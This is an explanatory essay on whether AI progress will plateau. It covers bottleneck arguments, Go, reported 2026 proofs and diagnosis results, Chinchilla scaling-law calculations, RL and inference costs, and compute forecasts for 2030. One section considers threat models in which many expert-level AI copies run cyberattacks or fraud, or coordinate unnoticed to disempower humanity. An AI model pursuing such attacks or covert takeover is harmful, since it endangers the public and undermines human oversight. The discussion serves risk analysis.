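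The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes an individual's cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, both of which people call intelligence. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes cognitive ability, but also rockets, fuel and thousands of suppliers. Vinding contrasts two models of growth. In one, human cognition is the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress, so once AI surpasses people at enough cognitive skills, the economy starts to double every few months or weeks. In the other, cognition is one bottleneck among many, and growth continues at roughly its recent pace even after AI surpasses people at every cognitive skill.

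Vinding thinks the model with many bottlenecks fits history better. Like Chollet, he credits tools and culture more than individual brains, which have not grown in the last 20,000 years. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Some important machines also have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, already convert about 90% of the energy they use into motion.

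Commenters disputed parts of this. Slower population growth explains much of the economic slowdown, and many technologies are far from their limits. For example, an ideal heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity when a house is 10°C warmer than the air outside, while current ones deliver about four.

Vinding's preferred model limits how quickly AI can change the economy, but not what AI can work out. It is a good argument against expecting the economy to double every few weeks, but a much weaker one against expecting harms for which the equipment already exists, such as an attack on a power grid through the power company's computers. Vinding says neither model is a reason to be unconcerned about AI.

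Experiments may be the tightest bottleneck in science. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* looks at automating research on chips, robotics and medicine, and expects the main constraint in most cases to be how many experiments laboratories can run. A shortage of robots might matter less at first, because AI could tell people what to do. According to *the industrial explosion*, such instructions could make ordinary manual workers about as productive as today's best, or more so. But that would enlarge the physical economy only by a moderate factor, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

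Another argument is that the returns to intelligence itself fall sharply. In the board game Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones, and with enough of them a person could beat even a perfect opponent. Humanity's factories, armies and institutions might give it a similar advantage over a superintelligent AI. This advantage shrinks if companies and governments give AI systems control of those resources.

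Diminishing returns in one technology are also weak evidence about the next one. Chemical explosives were improving slowly in 1920, but fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The example also partly supports Vinding, because knowing the physics was not enough to make a bomb. The United States also had to build enormous plants to enrich the uranium.

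### What Go does and doesn't show

Go is the best-known counterexample to the idea that AI capability levels off near human level. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without using any human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won by 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

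AlphaGo Zero's playing strength rose steeply at first and slowly later, but the curve flattened well above the human range. This fits Chalmers's doubt that human brains are near the limits of intelligence.

How quickly AI passes through the human range of ability depends on where that range is taken to start. Chess programs were beating amateurs in tournaments in 1967 but did not beat the world champion until 1997. The range from a good professional to the champion is much narrower than the range from a keen amateur to the champion.

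Go also allows fast learning because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play millions of games quickly and determine who won each one. Most open-ended work has none of these features. A government that adopts an economic policy may wait years for the results, and economists will then disagree about what caused them. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* adds that robots trained in simulation often fail in the real world. Go is therefore good evidence that AI can far surpass people where feedback is fast and clear, but not of how quickly it would do so elsewhere.

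### Results above expert level in 2026

Mathematics gives fast, clear feedback because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once a month later.

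On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checking programs accepted it.

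Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, had a similar breakthrough three days later. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). VP ≠ VNP had been an open problem since the late 1970s.

Few people expected this. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

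These results are strong evidence that a model trained on human writing can go beyond it, since the models could not have copied proofs that nobody had published. Reinforcement learning may explain how, because a proof checker can grade any number of attempts even when there is no human example for the model to imitate.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Others are still checking it, but if it is correct, the result did not require AI.

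Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The weaker results METR found on tasks that call for judgment are consistent with this.

Medicine is a better test, because doctors have to decide what to find out as well as what to conclude. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinical experts (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). In the test, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system receives a short summary of a case and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. A language model with the full case record gives the answers, and makes up a realistic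 test result if the record doesn't contain one. Another model then grades the final diagnosis against the correct one.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that the panel method raised the accuracy of existing models by an average of 11 percentage points, so better training data was not the only source of the system's ability.

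In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised the earlier version of the study because it included only 21 doctors, who couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Access to references closes less than a quarter of the gap on the hard cases. But the doctors in the later version still worked alone, and they were generalists, whereas a hospital would usually give cases like these to specialists or a team. The scoring also has a ceiling, because even a perfect score would only match the diagnoses doctors had already found.

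AI's lead over doctors was smaller in real cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study that gave OpenAI's o1 the records of patients whom a Boston emergency department had already treated. At triage, when doctors know least about a patient, o1's diagnosis was exact or very close in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for a physician. The smaller lead may be due as much to o1 being a fairly old model as to the records being messier.

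The evidence from medicine therefore shows that AI outperforms individual generalists, but not that it outperforms the best specialists. Any limit that human data places on AI capability could be very high in fields where a computer can check the answer, but much closer to expert level in fields where answers can only be judged against experts' conclusions.

### Dangers that don't require superhuman ability

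A ceiling near human level would rule out some dangers but not others. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* accepts that systems no smarter than people could help someone engineer a pathogen or manipulate the media, but sets these dangers aside because it considers superintelligence a much larger risk.

Superhuman ability matters most when an AI has to defeat capable, alert opponents. An AI that tried to seize control of a country would face soldiers, police and security experts, many with their own AI systems. If it could think only as well as they do, it would need another advantage, such as greater numbers or access that people had already given it.

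Many crimes and abuses require much less capability. A fraudster only has to fool one person in a thousand. If a competent attack on a computer network succeeds against 1% of targets, 10,000 copies of an expert-level AI, each attacking a different network, will break into about 100. Mass surveillance doesn't even require an expert, because the main obstacle has been the cost of labour. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million and still couldn't listen to every conversation. An AI that understood speech as well as an ordinary clerk could, if it were cheap enough.

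Expert-level systems can also achieve much more together when developers run many copies. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for a combined 880,000 hours, which is about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They must have duplicated some of each other's work, so the true equivalent is probably lower. Even if individual systems stopped improving, developers could run more of them as computing became cheaper.

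Running more copies of an AI helps least with physical work. Ten thousand AI biologists sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting for results. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, so expert advice from an AI adds most to the danger when that person already has them.

It is harder to say whether very large numbers of expert-level systems could permanently disempower humanity. They would have to coordinate without people noticing, and then keep power stations and chip factories running after people stopped cooperating. That would be very difficult today, for the reasons Vinding gives. It would become easier as companies automated more of the work in those plants, even if the systems became no more intelligent.

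## How steep are the diminishing returns in scaling laws?

A very high limit on AI capability matters little if each step towards it takes far more resources than the last. Researchers have measured these diminishing returns most precisely for pretraining loss, using scaling laws. Most of the formulas people argue about still come from two papers, published in 2020 and 2022, whose models are tiny or obsolete by today's standards.

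### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. (The first author is the Kaplan who is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) When compute was the limiting factor, the loss followed this formula, where C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant:

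L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, which lowers it by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This formula has no floor, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible and estimated where the formula would have to fail. Their recipe for efficient training put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more data. At roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, with around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, their compute formula predicted a lower loss than their data formula allowed for that amount of data. They thought this point could be ten times higher or lower. GPT-4's training later used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), and GPT-4 was a clear improvement on GPT-3.

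The contradiction came largely from how Kaplan and colleagues split compute between model size and data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. One reason for the difference was that the 2020 experiments used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long training runs. This schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink, and using the same one for every run made the short runs perform worse than they could have.

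Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. So the returns people saw in 2020 were poor partly because developers were dividing their compute badly between model size and training data.

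### What the terms mean

The Chinchilla scaling law gives the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

- **E** is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
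- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data for a limited number of steps. It shrinks as the data grows.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

E is above zero because most text could reasonably continue in several ways. If a sentence reports the result of a fair coin toss, a perfect predictor can give "heads" a probability of only 0.5, which produces a loss of 0.69 on that word. An average loss of 1.69 means a perfect predictor would give the correct token a typical probability of about 18%.

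The value of E depends on the kind of text and on how developers split it into tokens. Chinchilla's loss on code from GitHub was 0.337 bits per byte, about half its loss of 0.667 on a collection of web pages. So an OpenAI model can have a loss of 0.76 on the company's code without contradicting a floor of 1.69 on general text.

The irreducible loss limits how far prediction error can fall, but that is different from a limit on ability. In a thought experiment from Kaplan and colleagues, adding random tokens to every test text raises every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse at anything. A model's distance from the irreducible loss is therefore more informative than the loss itself, and a small reduction in that distance might improve ability a lot. Some evidence for this comes from outside language. A comment on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* describes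 experiments with other generative models, in which performance after fine-tuning for classification kept improving as the loss approached its irreducible level.

Nobody can measure E directly, because nobody has a perfect predictor of text. Researchers estimate it as the value the fitted curve approaches as N and D go to infinity, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

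For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters (N) and tokens (D) by ten raises training compute a hundredfold, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

A hundred times the compute therefore reduces the total loss by 6% and halves the reducible loss, from 0.247 to 0.124. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, out of a possible 18.5%. These small gains per token accumulate over a long text. On average, the larger model would assign a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^53 times higher than Chinchilla would.

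Increasing only one input is less effective. If the data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85.

If developers divide compute C optimally between parameters and data, the model-size and data terms stay in a fixed ratio, and the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With these constants the exponent is −0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)).

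This figure is less certain than it looks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got noticeably different constants. One cause was that the 2022 paper rounded its estimate of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term over 10% too large for typical datasets. The other cause, which the original team confirmed, was that its fitting program had stopped too early.

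| | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss with both multiplied by ten | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Extra compute to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |

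Under the refit, halving the loss above the floor takes much less compute, but there is less to gain because the floor is higher. The two changes are connected, since a curve that flattens sooner must fall faster above the floor to match the same data. The difference between the floors is large enough to matter, even though both fits use much the same experiments. With the published constants, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute gives a loss of 1.81, but under the refit no amount of compute would get the loss below 1.82.

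The refit is uncertain too, with standard errors of about 0.02 for both α and β. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute under the refit, but about 40 times if both exponents are higher by that amount and about 60 times if both are lower. The 2022 paper's own error ranges were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range as narrow as one of them would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the original team probably had fewer than 500.

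### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner gave an intuitive argument for slower AI progress in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Someone who has read and understood ten good economics books knows a lot of economics, but reading a hundred more probably won't even double their knowledge. Sumner connected this to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next model, then known as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

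In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the writer Gwern points out that the phrase can mean either the flattening that scaling laws have always predicted or results worse than the laws predict. In a reply to Sumner, Gwern said that AI developers already knew about the first kind in detail and had used it to plan their models. Returns to scale had diminished from the beginning, including during the years of most obvious progress. The Bloomberg report would matter only if it was evidence of the second kind.

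For example, for a model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided evenly between size and data, the published formula predicts a loss of about 1.86, which already accounts for diminishing returns. A measured loss of 1.90 would mean that something had gone wrong, perhaps with the data or the training run, or that the formula no longer applied.

News reports rarely contain enough information to tell these cases apart. Gwern listed several things that the 2024 rumours could have meant:

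- The training run could have failed for technical reasons.
- The developer might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute, when the jumps between earlier generations had been closer to a hundredfold.
- The loss could have fallen as expected while benchmark scores didn't improve.
- Benchmark scores could have improved without users finding the model more helpful.

Only some of these would be bad news for further scaling. A small increase in compute, for instance, should produce a small improvement.

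Developers use the predicted curve in a similar way when they design models. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI fits the formula L = A·C^−α + E to a series of models of increasing size, then compares each proposed design change with the curve. An efficiency gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute to reach the same loss as the new one. The team tests changes at several sizes because the benefits often shrink as compute grows.

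Results can also be better than an old curve predicts, as when Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute. The 2026 loss data include a recent acceleration (see "Which measure of progress should be extrapolated?").

### How shrinking returns can give steady progress

Suppose returns to compute are logarithmic, so that a test score rises by 20 points each time compute increases tenfold. If a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit a year, the first 20 points take nine years and the next 20 take ninety. But if the developer quadruples compute every year, the score rises by about 12 points every year. Each added unit of compute still raises the score by less than the one before, but the exponential growth in compute offsets this.

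If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the reducible loss also falls by a constant percentage each year. If compute quadruples annually, the reducible loss halves about every 3.2 years under the published constants and every 2.8 years under the refit. If compute grows by only 50% a year, the halving times become about 11 years and 9.6 years. The growth rate of compute therefore affects the timing far more than the choice between the two fits does. The section "Can growth in inputs keep outrunning diminishing returns?" discusses whether that growth can continue.

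In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that AI progress has been impressive over time but poor per unit of resources. He inverts the 2020 formula to show that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, where accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss. Computer scientists would usually consider a method a failure if its compute requirements grew this quickly. Ord adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed at every level of accuracy without making the curve less steep.

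Diminishing returns would be much less steep if the exponents were higher. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theoretical models suggest exponents of about one half, and encouraged researchers to find methods that raise the fitted values. If α and β were both 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times as much compute.

Ord also accepts that the benefits of AI might grow much faster than its scores. A company may rationally spend a hundred times more on a slightly more accurate model if the improvement makes it good enough to do a valuable job. Harms might also grow faster than scores. A scaling law can show that the next reduction in loss will be expensive, but it can't show that dangerous abilities are too expensive to reach unless we know how those abilities relate to loss.

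### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers also use compute for RL and for inference, where it goes mainly toward writing longer chains of reasoning. In 2025 Ord estimated the returns to both from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the estimate and replies to it.

The charts show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Using about 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, while using about 100 times as much compute for RL raised it from around 33% to around 66%. Because the RL line was roughly half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and if RL adds exactly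 33 points per hundredfold increase, the figure is about 4,300 times.

At first, scaling up RL still improved models for little extra compute because developers were using so little of it, but a developer can get this advantage only once. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger.

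Ord also tried to separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of the longer answers it makes possible. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RL added 9 percentage points and longer answers added another 15, or 63% of the total gain. On a mock AIME test, he found that longer answers produced 45 of the 49 points gained, or 92%. He cautioned that the straight lines behind this estimate must bend as scores approach 100%.

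If most of the gain comes from longer answers, the improved models cost more to use. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but someone has to pay for inference compute, the compute used to produce answers, every time. Longer answers are also an imperfect substitute for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to make up the difference. It also finds that the benefit of more inference compute levels off, and that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget.

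Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by making longer answers productive, but disputes how lasting the problem is. It first objects that the RL evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain only a few points. In one study of RL at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the steepness of the line. Microsoft has since reported logarithmic RL gains over thousands of training steps, which suggests that the method keeps working but with diminishing returns.

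The other objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the cost of answering would be offset in two to three years. But some of this trend may be an artefact of benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well.

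In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research questions whether rising answering costs are a sign of unsustainable progress, since larger tasks take more work for people too. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3 that a person would do for $100, and a later model does a ten-hour task for $30 that a person would do for $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but AI still costs 3% as much as a person. That kind of progress can continue without making AI uncompetitive. If the later model instead needed $900 to do the ten-hour task, much of the improvement would have come from raising spending almost to the cost of a person, and developers couldn't repeat that increase.

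Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, and illustrates this with invented data. It makes an exception for some results, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to what a human would cost.

Ord uses nearly the same test. He accepts that AI becomes no less competitive if the tasks AI agents can do get three times longer each year and the cost of doing them also triples. The dispute is about whether costs have been growing faster than task lengths, and Ord thought it plausible that they had.

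A follow-up on Redwood Research's blog checked this with METR's data. For tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, successful attempts by recent frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this share had not risen as the models improved. Even when only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labour were counted, time horizons still doubled about every three months. The follow-up also found that Ord's method overestimates hourly costs, because it divides the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon, and the budget also has to cover some much longer tasks. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while under Ord's method reaching a horizon of that length took a budget of over $10.

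This is good evidence against Ord's claim about costs on METR's tasks. The follow-up mostly counts successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper than failures, but the trend still wasn't upward with failures included. The follow-up doesn't show that RL itself has become more efficient, and it doesn't cover projects with huge numbers of agents, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution.

### Why the curve might continue or stop

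None of these formulas explains why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists can say when that law fails, such as at high pressure, where the molecules' own volume matters, because they have a theory of molecules. No theory of scaling laws is nearly as well established.

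Several proposed explanations trace the power law to the structure of the data. Kaplan and colleagues mention simpler statistical models in which the exponent is roughly one divided by the number of features that matter, so progress is slower on data with more of these features. In Michaud and colleagues' quantization model of neural scaling (2023), a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most commonly useful. Skills such as ending a sentence with a full stop help with a huge amount of text, while others help only with rare topics.

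A simple example shows how this produces a power law. Suppose the usefulness of the kth skill is proportional to k^−1.5. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is roughly proportional to n^−0.5, so learning four times as many skills halves the reducible loss. This pattern continues as long as there are rarer skills to learn and the training data contains enough examples of them.

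If the list instead ended at 10,000 skills, the loss from missing skills would be lower by a constant amount, and a researcher fitting the usual formula would get a slightly lower value of E. Until the model had learned the last skill, the curve would look almost identical to the curve for an endless list. Progress would then stop at a loss above the researcher's estimated floor. On this theory, a power law can continue for a long time, but a good fit doesn't show where it will end.

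The exponent can also change with scale. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula made of smoothly joined power-law segments, and reports that it describes and extrapolates results well on a wide variety of tasks. But if the exponent next changes at a scale beyond the largest model anyone has trained, existing results may contain no sign of it.

Scaling laws have sometimes extrapolated well. In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations to estimate the best model size for Gopher's budget, which was almost 200 times larger, and Chinchilla's success supported their estimate. But this tested how to divide compute between model size and training data, and a scaling law can get that right while being wrong about the loss at much larger scales. The team also noticed that small and large models implied somewhat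 different trends, but left this curvature out of its formula.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can disagree. They created an artificial set of training results and found two versions of the Chinchilla formula whose fitting errors were within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the two versions differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. On four sets of real results, fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146.

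Some of this disagreement comes from poor fitting, as it did in the 2022 paper. On the real data, the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, and a better search would rule out some of the competing curves. But a better search isn't always enough, since both curves in the artificial example were already close to the best possible fit.

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one that combines model size and data differently. When fitted to a full set of training runs, the two had similar errors on the most distant predictions, 2.46 for Chinchilla and 2.32 for the revised formula. When fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the runs, Chinchilla's error was 9.82 and the revised formula's was 1.57. Chinchilla still accounted for about 95% of the variation in that smaller selection, so its fit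 there gave little indication of how poorly it would predict further out.

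## Can growth in inputs keep outrunning diminishing returns?

If each improvement in AI takes more resources than the last, steady progress requires resources that grow exponentially. Developers can buy more chips, electricity and training data, and find methods that use them more efficiently. AI systems also now do a growing share of the research, and this input is unusual because AI progress increases it.

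### Chips, power and money

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

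Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of all AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it more recently grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. But newer chips are much better at running AI agents, and Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

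Training runs have grown faster than this. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010. A developer's training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if it takes a larger share of them or trains for longer, but neither can go on forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute quadrupled every year while the total grew by a factor of 2.6, a 25% share would reach 100% in a little over three years.

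Data centres have kept up so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Money may be a tighter limit. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue has helped pay for this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But if Anthropic's spending kept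 quadrupling each year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, roughly 8% of US GDP. Such growth could not continue for long unless AI also made the economy much larger.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examines whether training compute can keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

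| Constraint in 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits how fast a network can be trained. The network processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer in turn. Adding chips lets a developer use larger batches, but past a certain size these improve the network little more than smaller ones do, so training takes some minimum time however many chips there are.

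Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would be the first constraint and chips the second. Such a run would use 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The forecast has held up well so far. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and used about 4 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold growth a year from there gives about 8 × 10^26 by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data lists Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26, the highest estimate for any model. The starting point matters, though, because growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra was only about threefold a year. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

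Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would take another 210-fold increase, or growth of about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI calculated that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, after allowing for more efficient chips and longer training. That is only about six times the power of Colossus 2.

Data movement may become an obstacle sooner. As developers spread a training run over more chips, the chips spend more of their time moving data and less of it computing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts to hold back training at about 2 × 10^28 operations, around 21 times Astra's estimate. At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that scale in late 2028. Much larger batches might overcome the problem, if developers can make them work.

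Training data looks less restrictive because under the Chinchilla recipe the amount needed grows only with the square root of compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, including the token equivalent of images, video and audio, so the low end of that range would not be enough.

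Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, namely tasks and some way to grade the answers. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that developers have spent billions of dollars on PhDs, doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. The essay treats this as a bad sign, since people don't need special training for every piece of software they might one day use. The reliance on experts also means that part of the recent progress depends on an input that grows only as fast as developers can hire experts or automate the experts' work.

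All these figures concern what is feasible. In a follow-up report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again found that the trends could continue, and listed what might break them: a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or AI taking over much of AI research, which would probably speed progress up.

### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

Developers had already interrupted the trend for a while. In late 2024, news reports said that AI companies were no longer getting good enough returns from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says OpenAI "quietly retired" it. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

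GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold jump, like those between earlier generations, would have taken about 10^27 operations.

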